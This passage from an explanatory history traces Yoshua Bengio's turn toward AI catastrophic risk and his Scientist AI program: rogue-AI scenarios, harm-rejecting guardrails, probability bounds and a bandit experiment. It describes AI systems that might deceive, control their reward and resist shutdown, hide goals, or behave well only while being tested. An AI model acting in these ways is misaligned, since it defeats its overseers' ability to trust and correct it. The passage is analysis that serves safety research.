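Bengio took a middle position. He thought it was reasonable, though not certain, to expect a solution eventually, and he did not expect such machines soon. He added that one careless or power-hungry person might release a dangerous AI even if safe designs existed. He also liked Russell's emphasis on uncertainty because an AI that accounted for it could avoid actions it estimated might hurt people. His later guardrail for Scientist AI applies a similar rule.

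Bengio wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023) that he had been "looking the other way" in those years. He understood Russell's arguments intellectually but still felt good about his research. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away, and he expected society to gain large benefits well before then. He also thought it was hard to design safety mechanisms for systems nobody had yet invented.

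### From the pause letter to the Senate

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found incoherent answers, which suggested that it was still far from System 2 reasoning. But within a month or two, its command of language and apparent reasoning impressed him more and more. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reasoned noticeably better, although he thought its developers had probably changed little except the amount of computation, training and data.

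On March 29, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer AI systems*, Bengio signed an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. It asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, he wrote that he probably would not have signed a year earlier. He worried mostly about how people might use AI, especially for political manipulation, and about the concentration of power. He mentioned autonomous systems with harmful goals as a longer-term risk, but said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous.

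In May Bengio turned to the risk of losing control of AI. He published *AI Scientists*, his proposal for a system without goals, and then, on May 22, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. Later that month, he and Hinton were the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Accounts differ on when he first spoke out, partly because his warnings changed. TIME corrected the date in its September 2023 profile from May to March, while Lovely dates Bengio's warnings about extinction to May.

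Bengio answered the main objections in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* on June 24 and testified before a Senate subcommittee on July 25. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, he asked for independent audits, licenses for people and companies with access to highly capable systems, and much more research on safety. He also proposed strict requirements for, or a ban on, very advanced systems that might develop their own goals, such as those trained with reinforcement learning, until there was clear evidence of safety.

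### The shorter forecast

Bengio still thought AI lacked parts of System 2, but language models had made that gap look smaller than he had expected. He had also been working for more than two years on a new way to train large networks that might close the gap. He told the Senate that this work led him to believe a breakthrough could be near.

In the FAQ, Bengio's working hypothesis for how to build superhuman AI was essentially to apply the plan from his essay with Hu to existing generative networks. So the line of research that led to Scientist AI was also one of his reasons for alarm.

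The small experiments by Bengio's group were weak evidence for a forecast. He was right that progress on reasoning could be fast, even though most of it did not come from the method he was working on.

He gave his new estimate in slightly different forms:

| Document | What he was forecasting | Earlier estimate | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAQ, June 2023 | Superhuman AI | 20 to 100 years | 5 to 20 years, with 95% confidence |
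| Senate testimony, July 2023 | AI at or above human level on most cognitive tasks | A few decades to a century | A few years to a couple of decades |
| Essay, August 2023 | Human-level AI | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence |

The range barely changes when the confidence level and the event change, which suggests a rough judgment rather than a calculation. Bengio could treat the two events as nearly the same because he expected human-level AI to become superhuman almost automatically. Computers can exchange what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. From 2023, the range covers 2028 to 2043, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

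### From capability to danger

A short forecast is alarming only if such systems would be dangerous. Bengio's argument in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* has four main steps:

1. Brains are biological machines, so human-level intelligence is possible in a machine.
2. A computer that learned as well as a person would surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool the experience of its copies and read far more.
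3. Reinforcement learning already trains systems to pursue goals, so someone could build a superintelligent system that does so.
4. Unless its goals guarantee human well-being, such a system could cause a catastrophe, and nobody knows how to provide that guarantee.

This shows at most that someone could build a rogue AI. Bengio described several ways someone might come to build one. In the simplest, a person who wants to kill many people gives an AI that goal, which requires access to a sufficiently capable system but no mistake in its design.

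Other routes to catastrophe are accidental. Competing companies or armies may give their systems more autonomy, and a system may then adopt a harmful instrumental goal. It may also learn to control its own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading, and resist anyone who might cut that signal off. Bengio compared this to corporations, which society tells to maximize profit within the law, but some pollute because the fine is smaller than the profit, or lobby to change the law. Competition could also favor AI systems that are better at deceiving people, without anyone planning this.

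The FAQ turns the argument into a rough calculation. Readers estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation stays much the same:

- **A:** within ten years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost a midsize company could afford.
- **B:** if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal.
- **C:** if so, someone will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
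- **D:** if B or C happens, existing defenses will prevent a catastrophe.

The overall risk is then

P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

For example, if the four values are 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the risk is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.06. Bengio recommended averaging the result over many experts' estimates instead of relying on one set.

He also wrote that cutting the number of people with access by a factor of a thousand would reduce the risk by almost the same factor. This holds only if misuse by anyone is already unlikely. If a million people have access and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of misusing it, misuse by at least one of them is almost certain. With a thousand people, the chance is about 1 percent. The risk therefore falls about a hundredfold, which is still a large benefit but much smaller than he suggested.

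### The case against alarm

LeCun remained unconvinced. Bengio said in his Senate testimony that LeCun had also shortened his forecast and agreed that AI still lacked parts of reasoning. If that is right, the two disagreed mainly about control.

LeCun's best argument in the 2019 debate was that people correct the mistakes in a technology as they use it. Early jetliners lost wings, and early cars had no seat belts. Facebook stopped maximizing clicks when it found this was a bad objective. He also expected that an AI built only to stop a rogue system would win if the two had similar computing resources.

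Bengio agreed in the FAQ that a large and diverse set of safe AIs would help against a rogue one. But he worried most that someone would find a better algorithm and run it on existing hardware, producing a system far ahead of the others. Defenders would also need safe AI, and nobody yet knew how to guarantee its safety. In his testimony he added that people tend to fix loopholes only after someone has exploited them, and that with a powerful enough AI the first exploit could do irreparable harm.

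This reply is strongest if progress comes in sudden jumps. Bengio acknowledged that people and institutions would have a better chance to adapt if AI improved slowly. Neither side could show in 2023 how large the jumps would be, but Bengio thought the possible harm was serious enough to justify precautions.

Bengio said he used to agree with people who objected that planning for superhuman AI was like writing aviation rules before the Wright brothers. But with more than 100 million people using language models, he said, AI was well past that stage. Licensing, audits and monitoring also do not depend on knowing exactly what a future system will look like.

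Bengio disagreed with those who argued that alignment would solve itself because a superhuman AI would understand human values. He answered that a system can understand what people want without acting on it, just as companies find loopholes in laws whose purpose they understand. He also pointed out that fine-tuning with reinforcement learning rewards language models for pleasing human raters, which is different from telling the truth, and that this may encourage deception.

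In spring, Bengio wrote that risks become more uncertain as the time horizon grows, and he distanced himself from "long-termism" partly for this reason. In June, he answered the charge that extinction was too uncertain to plan for by distinguishing "uncertain" from "unlikely" and arguing that a plausible scenario with unclear details calls for more study. His shorter forecast mattered here because he had less reason to discount the risk as remote once he thought superhuman AI might be five years away.

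### What changed, and how Bengio remembers it

The new forecast led Bengio to question the value of his own work, which aimed to close the gap between existing AI and human intelligence. In the August essay he asked whether this was beneficial at all, given how people might use the results. He also came to think that some code should not be available to everyone, an idea that he wrote had never crossed his mind before 2023. In July he asked the Senate to limit access to the most capable models and their code. By late August he had told TIME that he intended to shift his work toward technical safety research.

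Bengio still believed that a few simple principles might explain intelligence, as the laws of physics explain the physical world, and that System 2 was the main missing part. He also kept using Bayesian tools. In the FAQ, he suggested AI systems that have no goals and answer questions by approximating the posterior probabilities of the possible answers. He was "quite confident" that such systems could be safe and useful, but warned that someone could easily build an agent around one, as Auto-GPT had done with ChatGPT. He applied the same Bayesian reasoning to the dispute among his colleagues, comparing overconfident researchers to maximum likelihood models that fit the same data but make different predictions where evidence is scarce. He recommended giving weight to every view consistent with facts and logic.

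Bengio's later recollections mostly agree with the 2023 documents. In November 2026, he said that he should have seen some of the most serious risks earlier and had focused on the good side of his work (CBS News, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*). He said he had made a "big pivot" in his research but no "U-turn about the nature of intelligence."

Bengio told Lovely in 2023 that he had only recently realized that someone might misuse a recipe for safe AI. He was too hard on himself, because he had raised a very similar concern in the 2019 debate, years before he acted on it.

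Press accounts made Bengio's change of mind look more sudden and more complete than his own account did. TIME reported that he had a "visceral" reaction on encountering ChatGPT, but he wrote that he first looked for its faults and that his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring. The BBC reported in a May 31, 2023 headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He denied ever saying this, and explained that he had described how emotionally hard it is to question work one has built a career on.

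Bengio has since changed his forecast again, telling CBS News that he now expects things to go wrong sooner because of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. He gave no new range of years, but said that LawZero had changed its research program to aim for results that could matter earlier.

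## The first scientist AI essays, May 2023 to February 2024

Bengio's essay *AI Scientists* exists in two versions that differ on what is safe. He published the first on May 7, 2023, and the next day a reader copied it in full onto LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In that version, the safe system builds theories and answers questions, but in the version now on his website, the "AI Scientist" only generates theories.

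### Two versions of the May 2023 essay

Bengio wrote in the original that it would be safe to use such a system only to model observations and answer questions about them. People would choose the questions, which might include what experiment to run next, and decide how to act on the answers. The system would have no goals, not even gaining knowledge.

The revision divides the work between two networks. The AI Scientist generates theories with probabilities close to P(theory | data). A second network learns only from the AI Scientist to estimate the posterior predictive, P(answer | question, data). Bengio calls this network the "AI Agent", although it does the question answering that he had described as safe in the original.

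He changed the name because one can ask the network how to achieve a goal. Suppose the engineer connects it to the pump's controls. Every second, a short program sends the network the latest pressure reading, asks what the controls should do next to get water flowing within the hour, and carries out the answer. The network and the program together pursue a goal, even though the network alone does not and its weights can be the same as when it answers questions about geology. The correct answer may be to override a safety valve if that is the fastest way to get water flowing.

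A theory of how the pump works doesn't specify how to operate its controls, so a system that produces only theories is further from being an agent. But the AI Scientist can train the AI Agent, so anyone who has the first network already has the main thing needed to build the second. Separating the two means that building an agent takes another round of training instead of a few lines of code.

The revision also adds a check for harm. Bengio objects that current safety tests are spot checks, in which evaluators try a limited number of questions and learn little about the rest. He suggests estimating the probability of major harm from each action just before a system takes it, and rejecting the action if the estimate exceeds a small threshold set by people. A network would have to do the checking, because people could not check every action themselves.

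| | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| The "AI Scientist" | Builds theories and answers questions | Only generates theories |
| Question answering | Safe | The job of the "AI Agent", which can direct action |
| Judging whether an action is harmful | Left to people | Automatic, with a threshold set by people |
| AI that acts in the world | Banned unless proven safe | Banned unless proven safe, or subject to the harm check |

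The date of the revision is unknown, but a copy of Bengio's page stored on May 21, 2025 already contains the new text. He drew the same distinction in *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*, a talk he gave on December 10, 2023, which suggests that he rewrote the essay around then, though he could have done so earlier or later. The well-known comparison with a physicist who never runs an experiment appears only in the revision, as does the well-known argument that even infinite data can be consistent with several causal theories, so neither passage is evidence of what he thought in May 2023.

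In the December talk, Bengio called a pure scientist a "simple but incomplete solution." It would be useful to researchers, but he expected that defending against hostile AI systems would probably require an agent. He therefore needed a way to make an agent safe, which he illustrated with a robot choosing between two doors. The robot has two equally probable theories. Under the first, people die if it goes left, and it gets cake if it goes right. Under the second, it gets cake if it goes left, and nothing happens if it goes right. A robot that picks one theory at random and acts on it will go left half the time, and the first theory is true in half of those cases, so it kills people with probability 0.25. A robot that considers both theories goes right, because no one dies there under either theory.

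### A rule for rejecting actions

Bengio developed this into a research program in February 2024. He first asked whether unlimited computing power would be enough to design a provably safe AI, and then how to approximate that ideal.

He represents theories as computer programs, because programs can express any computable function. If programs can be any length, the set should include the correct theory, or at least the best one people could conceive. The prior favors short theories, as in the 2025 paper, and is proportional to 2^(−L) for a program of L bits. There are 2^L strings of L bits, so if every string were a program, each length would add the same amount to the total, which would be infinite. The usual solution is to use a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another.

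The data then rule out most of these programs. Bengio calls the programs, or theories, that keep a high posterior probability plausible, assuming that the data are genuine and not consistently wrong. If any plausible theory predicts that an action will cause major harm, the AI should not take it. Bengio reasons that the correct theory is itself plausible, so this rule blocks any action that the correct theory predicts will cause major harm.

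The theories also have to specify what counts as harm. Bengio proposed that the AI would consider every plausible interpretation of harm found in human culture, perhaps guided by a text such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. He did not want people to label examples, because a network could fit the labels too closely and fail to learn the concept behind them.

As a formula, the rule rejects action a in context c if there is a theory H for which

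P(H, harm | a, c, data) > threshold

The left side is the probability that H is true and harm follows. If the proposed action does not itself change how probable H is, this equals the posterior of H times the probability of harm under H. For restarting the pump, the values are:

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Worn switch | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
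| Blocked outlet | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

With a threshold of one in fifty, the blocked outlet alone is enough to stop the restart. Averaging over the theories gives 0.093 and leads to the same decision.

At the same threshold, the formula is never stricter than averaging, even though a single theory is enough to block an action. The average is the sum of all the joint probabilities, so it cannot be smaller than any one of them. The formula can also be much more lenient. Suppose the engineer replaces the blocked-outlet theory with five, one for each object that might be stuck there, and each has a posterior of 0.02. Each joint probability is then 0.018, which is below the threshold of one in fifty, so the rule allows the restart even though the average is still 0.093. Many slightly different programs can describe the same danger, so a practical version of the rule would have to group them.

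In December, Bengio worried about a different problem with averages. If the correct theory were the only one to predict a catastrophe, the average would be very low. The formula doesn't solve this, because multiplying by a small posterior also gives a small joint probability. The rule in words does better, since it depends only on whether a theory is plausible and whether it predicts harm. But someone then has to decide how improbable a theory can be and still count as plausible.

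That choice matters because the correct theory can have a low posterior. Suppose that under one theory the pump's seal never fails, and under another it fails only in extreme cold. If describing the exception takes 20 more bits, the second theory starts about a million times less probable. Data with no days of extreme cold won't change that ratio, so the harm probability of about one in a million will fall below most thresholds. A threshold of one in a billion would catch it, but also many far-fetched theories that would block almost everything. Later in 2024, Bengio and others proved theorems about when such a rule bounds the true probability of harm.

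### Errors in the approximate posterior

Bengio wanted a system that becomes safer as it gets more computation. He contrasted this with reinforcement learning, where a more capable system is better at finding gaps between the reward and what people intended. In both versions of the May essay, he claimed that larger networks trained for longer are guaranteed to converge on the Bayesian answers. By December he was more careful, and told his audience that covering all the modes was not guaranteed.

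In February 2024, Bengio divided errors into missing modes (right theories that the network misses), spurious modes (wrong theories that it rates as plausible) and slightly inaccurate probabilities for the right theories. He thought more training could fix small inaccuracies, and that researchers could also measure them and leave a margin for error. Spurious modes would mostly make the system too cautious. They are also easy to find, because the network generates these theories itself and training can check them against the data. Missing modes are the serious danger because, as with GFlowNets, the network's own samples do not reveal them.

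The pump shows the difference, again with a threshold of 0.02:

| Error | Posterior of the blocked outlet | Highest joint probability with harm | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.09 | Don't restart |
| Slightly inaccurate probability | 0.08 | 0.072 | Don't restart |
| Missing mode | 0 | 0.003 | Restart |
| Spurious, harmless theories hold 80% of the probability | 0.02 | 0.018 | Restart |

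The last row is an exception to Bengio's view of spurious modes. Probabilities add up to 1, so any probability given to wrong theories leaves less for the right ones. If the wrong theories predict no harm and have enough probability, the system becomes less cautious. This is still a smaller problem than a missing mode, because sampling would quickly reveal theories with 80 percent of the probability.

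### Testing the remedies

One remedy is off-policy training, in which the network trains on theories from a more exploratory source than its current beliefs. Bengio said his group's simplest method was to raise the "temperature" of the GFlowNet, which makes the probabilities of its options more even. If one of two options has a probability of 1 percent, a temperature of 2 raises it to about 9 percent. A theory that requires choosing the unlikely option five times then turns up about once in 160,000 attempts instead of once in ten billion, but a theory that requires twenty such choices still turns up only about once in 6 × 10^20.

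Exploration therefore finds only theories that differ from familiar ones in a few respects. Bengio hoped that networks could do better by recognizing patterns. If three plausible theories sit at three corners of a square, a network might predict a fourth at the remaining corner. He acknowledged that without such a pattern the method would be no better than MCMC. A dangerous exception to an otherwise reliable rule may not fit any pattern.

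A second remedy is to make the system consider every theory people have already written down. This can work well for theories that can be scored. Suppose a maintenance manual mentions the blocked outlet. Its prior times likelihood is 0.001, compared with 0.003 for the worn switch, so the network should give the blocked outlet a third as much probability. If the network gives it almost none, training can reveal the mistake without using any other theory.

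Bengio also argued that human theories would start with an advantage, because the AI could describe one by citing it. Citing one paper out of 100 million takes about 27 bits, while describing a new theory might take thousands. Citing a false theory takes just as few bits, so the system has to use data to rule it out. Many human theories are also too vague to score. "Old pumps are unreliable" does not assign a probability to a particular log, so someone has to make it precise first.

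In the talk, Bengio described the resulting guarantee as "not worse than any human." If any person would foresee a harm using a theory that fits the data, the AI should foresee it too. He accepted that an action could still be very dangerous in a way nobody had foreseen. This is a serious limitation for a system meant to be more capable than people, because its actions may be unlike anything people have theories about.

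He also argued that a gap might be less harmful than it seems, because the same network would both propose actions and check them. An AI that lacked a theory could not use that theory to plan something harmful. Sharing the network protects against plans that exploit the gap, but not against accidents. A network whose theories don't include a blocked outlet may propose the restart because it predicts that the pump will work.

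A third remedy is to compute more after receiving a question. The system could keep sampling theories before a risky decision, much as the Go program AlphaGo explores further moves before it plays. It could also search directly for bad outcomes by sampling from P(H | harm, a, c, data), the probability of each theory given that the action causes harm. The blocked outlet appears in 10 percent of ordinary samples, but in about 97 percent (0.09 / 0.093) of samples drawn this way.

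This makes the search much more efficient when the network represents the theory but assigns it a low probability. If the network doesn't represent the theory, the same search produces only the worn switch. Confidence intervals have the same weakness. If 1,000 sampled outcomes include no harm, the usual 95 percent upper limit on the probability of harm is about 0.3 percent, but that limit is valid only if the samples come from the true posterior.

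Bengio thought it would be even better to prove mathematically that no plausible theory is dangerous, an approach his collaborator David Dalrymple proposed to explore. A branch-and-bound proof divides all possible theories into groups, calculates an upper limit on the joint probability of harm and any single theory in each group, and subdivides the groups whose limit exceeds the threshold. It could cover theories that nobody has thought of. Without examining each theory individually, however, it is difficult to establish an upper limit on how well any theory in a group could explain the data.

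Finally, Bengio wanted training to favor theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little error, so that people could inspect the theories instead of the network's internal activity. One commenter on *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a LessWrong copy of the February essay, thought this was the most important part of the plan and worried that researchers would spend nearly all their effort on probabilistic inference. Even with a perfect posterior over theories, people couldn't tell whether a theory really predicts harm if they couldn't read it. The problem of getting a model to report what it predicts, rather than what a person would believe, is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

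Others in the discussion doubted that the AI could do anything under the rule. A theory such as "any action that people don't understand is harmful" may be hard to rule out, and if it has a posterior of 5 percent, the one-in-fifty rule blocks every such action. Doing nothing can also cause harm, as when a plane is about to crash. One reader replied that an overcautious AI could still do valuable research, and that the greater danger was its operators raising the threshold until the AI became useful. Bengio did not say how to set the threshold.

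### What early readers objected to

The original essay had a mixed reception on LessWrong. Several readers were encouraged that such a prominent researcher took the danger seriously, but one asked what would make the system safe. It might be safe because it could not act or because it had no motive to do harm, and each explanation faced a different objection.

Some readers worried that a network trained only to predict might develop hidden goals that were not part of its training objective, and give accurate answers until a false one served those goals. A commenter on Bengio's next essay, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, said his arguments still did not address this problem. The revision does not address it either. In it, Bengio wrote that the AI Scientist has no goal and does not plan, but this describes the intended system and not necessarily the network that training produces.

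The February essay offers only a partial answer. A network trained to zero error on every question could not deceive, but training covers only a limited sample of questions. A network could match the posterior on those and answer others deceptively. As with a missing mode, it would then look safe in every case anyone had checked.

Bengio and his colleagues later took up the problem that an accurate predictor might have hidden goals, which LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* calls a "deeper worry". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio argued that predictors with agency make up an exponentially small share of all possible predictors, so one is unlikely to arise by accident. This argument is reassuring only if training does not favor predictors with agency.

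Other readers objected that a question-answering system is easy to turn into an agent. One suggested that a system like Auto-GPT could use an AI scientist as a component, and another cited the writer Gwern's argument that AI tools tend to become agents. Bengio effectively conceded this point. He gave the same warning about Auto-GPT in June 2023, and in the revision he named the question-answering network the AI Agent.

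Renaming the network does not stop people from using it as an agent. A comment on the 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues points out that a program that rates chess moves becomes a player once someone uses its ratings to choose moves. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* notes that even a system that only gives advice could lead to an agent, since its answer to "How can cancer be cured?" might include building one. The harm check addresses this problem better than renaming does, because it can reject such a step, provided that its estimate of harm is good and people use the check.

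Bengio later added building an agent to the plan. He told 80,000 Hours that an honest predictor could be the basis for an agent with similar guarantees. The interviewer, Wiblin, wrote that the biggest practical objection until then had been that people want agents.

The third common objection was misuse. One reader argued that a scientist AI would speed up technology while leaving people's ethics as poor as before. He thought AI would eventually have to help with ethics too, and that an agent might then be the better design. Another pointed out that a hostile AI would not need to be a great scientist if it could use the discoveries of one. Some readers saw a more limited role for scientist AIs, which could work on alignment while agents were banned.

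In the original, Bengio acknowledged that a safe design would not stop people from building unsafe ones, and he called for regulation and international agreements. In the revision, he also lists help with bioweapons and cyberattacks among the issues that his approach "avoids altogether." This claim is too strong, because a correct theory of how a virus spreads is useful for making both vaccines and weapons, even if the system that produced it has no goals and never answers a question.

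## Bounding the probability of harm, 2024

In February 2024, Bengio proposed rejecting an action if the joint probability of some theory and harm was too high, but he did not prove that actions that pass this test are unlikely to cause harm. That August, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proved two upper bounds on the true probability of harm. The oracle in the title is a hypothetical system that knows the exact posterior probability of every theory and the probability of harm under each.

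The bounds are meant for a guardrail that checks each action just before an agent takes it. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, an essay about the paper, Bengio adds a reason not to rely on tests before release. An AI might recognize that it is being tested and behave well only until the test ends.

Suppose ten theories fit the data equally well, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. Under one theory, an action has a 0.9 probability of causing harm, and under the other nine it causes no harm. The average probability is 0.09, which is ten times too low if the first theory is right. The highest estimate, 0.9, can't be below the correct one, whichever theory is right. Real theories are not equally plausible, so a guardrail also needs a threshold for how plausible a theory must be before its estimate is considered.

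The paper uses these symbols:

- τ is a theory, and τ* is the true one, which generated the data.
- D is the data so far.
- x is the context, including the proposed action.
- P(harm | x, τ, D) is the probability of harm if τ is true.

The guardrail has to find an upper bound on P(harm | x, τ*, D) without knowing τ*, and reject the action if that bound exceeds a threshold C. Both theorems assume that the theories can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends, and that τ* is on the list with a prior above zero. Computer programs can be listed in this way.

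### Independent observations

In the simpler case, every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. The posterior of the true theory then tends to 1, as the mathematician J. L. Doob proved in 1949. To see why, compare τ* with a single rival τ. Each observation z adds

log [P(z | τ*) / P(z | τ)]

to the logarithm of the odds in favor of τ*. The average of this quantity is KL(τ*‖τ), which is positive unless the two theories predict exactly the same distribution. The odds therefore grow without limit. Doob's theorem also covers an infinite list of rivals.

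The growth can be slow when the theories disagree only about rare events. Suppose a valve fails in 1 percent of tests under the true theory and in 2 percent under a rival theory with a description ten bits shorter. Each test adds an average of about 0.0045 bits of evidence for the true theory, so it takes about 2,200 tests to offset the ten-bit difference.

The guardrail picks the cautious theory τ̃, the one with the largest product P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D). Bengio and colleagues prove that, once there is enough data,

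P(harm | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(harm | x, τ̃, D)

The proof is short. Write p(τ) for the posterior of a theory and h(τ) for the probability of harm under it. After enough data, τ* is the most probable theory, so p(τ*) ≥ p(τ̃). Multiplying by h(τ̃) gives the first inequality below, and the second holds because τ̃ has the largest product:

p(τ*) h(τ̃) ≥ p(τ̃) h(τ̃) ≥ p(τ*) h(τ*)

Dividing the two ends by p(τ*) gives the bound.

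Unlike the February rule, this one uses the product only to choose a theory, then takes that theory's full estimate of harm as the bound. In the pump example, the blocked outlet has the largest product, 0.09, so the bound is 0.9. Splitting the blocked-outlet theory into five, which could lead the February rule to allow a dangerous restart, does not change the bound, because each of the five products is still larger than the worn switch's 0.003.

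But suppose the blocked outlet had a posterior of only one in 10,000. Its product would be 0.00009, so the worn switch would set the bound instead, lowering it to about 0.01. That would be far too low if the outlet were in fact blocked. The theorem allows such errors until the true theory has the highest posterior, and the engineer can't use it to work out how much data that requires or whether she already has enough. The rule can also be far too strict. If every other theory predicted exactly zero harm, a theory with a posterior of one in a billion would set the bound and could block the action by itself.

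The theorem also requires each theory to predict a different distribution of observations. It therefore does not apply to the three theories about storks and births, which fit the same survey equally well.

### Dependent observations

An agent's observations are not independent, because it chooses actions in light of what it has seen and those actions affect what it sees next. The second theorem allows for this, and for several theories that predict the same observations. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. For any δ between 0 and 1, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that

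P(τ* | D) ≥ δ × P(τ*)

holds at every moment, however long the data continue. If the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and δ is 0.05, its posterior stays above 0.005 forever with a probability of at least 95 percent.

The proof uses the quantity W = 1 / P(τ* | D), which rises when the data make the true theory, τ*, less probable. Suppose a coin is fair, and under the only rival theory, which has the same prior probability, it lands heads 90 percent of the time. W starts at 2. After one toss, it is 2.8 if the coin lands heads and 1.2 if it lands tails, so its average is still 2. In general, W never rises on average when the true theory generates the data. Bengio and colleagues compare it to the price of a stock that nobody can expect to profit from. If such a price had more than a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy the stock, sell it if it reached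 that level, and profit on average. The limit on that chance is Ville's inequality, from 1939, and the result follows directly from it.

The guarantee can't be improved much. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.1 and gives the first observation a probability of 0.05, while the rival gives it a probability of 1, and the two agree about everything afterward. If that observation occurs, the true theory's posterior drops to about 0.0055 and stays there.

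Dividing the largest product by δ × P(τ*) turns this result into a bound on harm. With a prior of 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this multiplies the product by 20,000, which usually gives a useless bound above 1. Bengio and colleagues therefore prefer to use a set of plausible theories. They rank the theories by posterior and keep each one whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and everything ranked above it. If α is less than δ × P(τ*), the set always contains the true theory with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The true probability of harm then cannot exceed the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set.

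| Theory | Posterior | Combined with those above | Ratio | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power cut | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Worn switch | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| Blocked outlet | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

With α = 0.2, the set excludes the blocked outlet and the bound is 0.01, lower than the ordinary average of 0.093. A worst-case rule can therefore be less cautious than averaging. But the blocked outlet has a prior of 0.25, so if it is the true theory, the theorem applies at α = 0.2 only when δ is above 0.8, which means a confidence below 20 percent. For 95 percent confidence, α must be below 0.0125, which puts all three theories in the set and raises the bound to 0.9.

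People can choose δ, but they do not know the prior of the true theory. If a theory's prior halves with each bit needed to describe it, a true theory that takes 100 bits has a prior of about 8 × 10^−31, and α has to be below about 4 × 10^−32 for 95 percent confidence. A theory of anything as complicated as the world would be much longer. The guardrail's guarantee therefore depends on a guess about how complex the true theory is.

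### Cohen's cautious agents

The idea of planning for the worst plausible theory came from Michael Cohen's earlier work. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) described an agent that collects its most probable world models until their total posterior probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under whichever of these models is worst for that policy. Because a pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, it sometimes lets a mentor, such as a person, choose the action instead.

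Under their main safety theorem, a sufficiently high β makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause any given event in a suitable class, even one the designers did not think to specify as a danger. The 2024 guardrail needs a definition of harm, but it can be attached to any agent and does not treat every new event as suspect. Its rule for choosing plausible theories, and the proof that the true theory stays among them, came almost unchanged from a 2022 paper on imitation learning by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda.

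Cohen and Hutter accepted that their agent would be intractable and hoped for good approximations to Bayesian reasoning. The 2024 paper has the same problem. It proposes amortized inference as a solution and cites the work on sampling causal graphs and chains of thought as evidence that this is feasible.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game small enough for exact calculation. The agent repeatedly chooses one of ten arms, like the levers of a slot machine. For each arm, the agent knows which of ten features are present. A hidden list determines which features are worth a point, and an arm's average reward is its total points. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. Each of the 1,024 possible hidden lists is a theory, and all have the same prior. The agent favors arms with a high expected reward.

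If a reward exceeds the average of the best arm, the bandit explodes and the agent dies. Otherwise the episode ends after 25 moves, or sooner if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers compared four guardrails, each of which rejects an arm if its estimate of harm is above C:

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm |
|---|---|
| Independent-data rule | The probability under the theory with the largest product |
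| Plausible-set rule | The highest probability in the plausible set |
| Posterior predictive | The average over all theories |
| "Cheating" | The probability under the true theory |

The first guardrail's guarantee does not apply here, because the observations depend on the agent's earlier moves and different hidden lists can predict the same rewards.

In 10,000 episodes, the cheating guardrail had no deaths when C was small enough, but a moderately high death rate when C was 0.1. The design of the game explains this result, and also shows how much reward safety costs:

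| Arm's average reward, compared with the best arm | Chance of an explosion per move | Over 25 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 1 point lower | 16% | 99% |
| 2 points lower | 2.3% | 44% |
| 3 points lower | 0.13% | 3.3% |

With C = 0.1, a guardrail with access to the truth rejects the best arm and any arm one point below it. The agent gives up at least two points per move and can still have a 44 percent chance of dying. With C = 0.01, it gives up at least three points per move, and its risk is no more than 3.3 percent. Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk of many actions, so a guardrail for a system that acts millions of times would need a very low threshold or a limit on the risk of the whole sequence.

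A guardrail that does not know the truth gives up more reward. Each hidden list has a prior of 1/1,024, so 95 percent confidence requires α to be below about 0.00005. At the start, the plausible set contains all 1,024 lists, including, for any given arm, one in which all of its features count. Any arm with at least as many features as the best arm's average reward would therefore look at least 50 percent likely to explode. Arms have five features on average, and the best average reward is usually about four, so at any threshold below 50 percent this guardrail would reject most arms before the first move.

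Bengio describes the results as consistent with the theory. They show how the rules behave when the true theory is certain to be on the list and a computer can calculate every posterior exactly, but not whether a neural network could supply those posteriors in a realistic setting.

### If the true theory is missing

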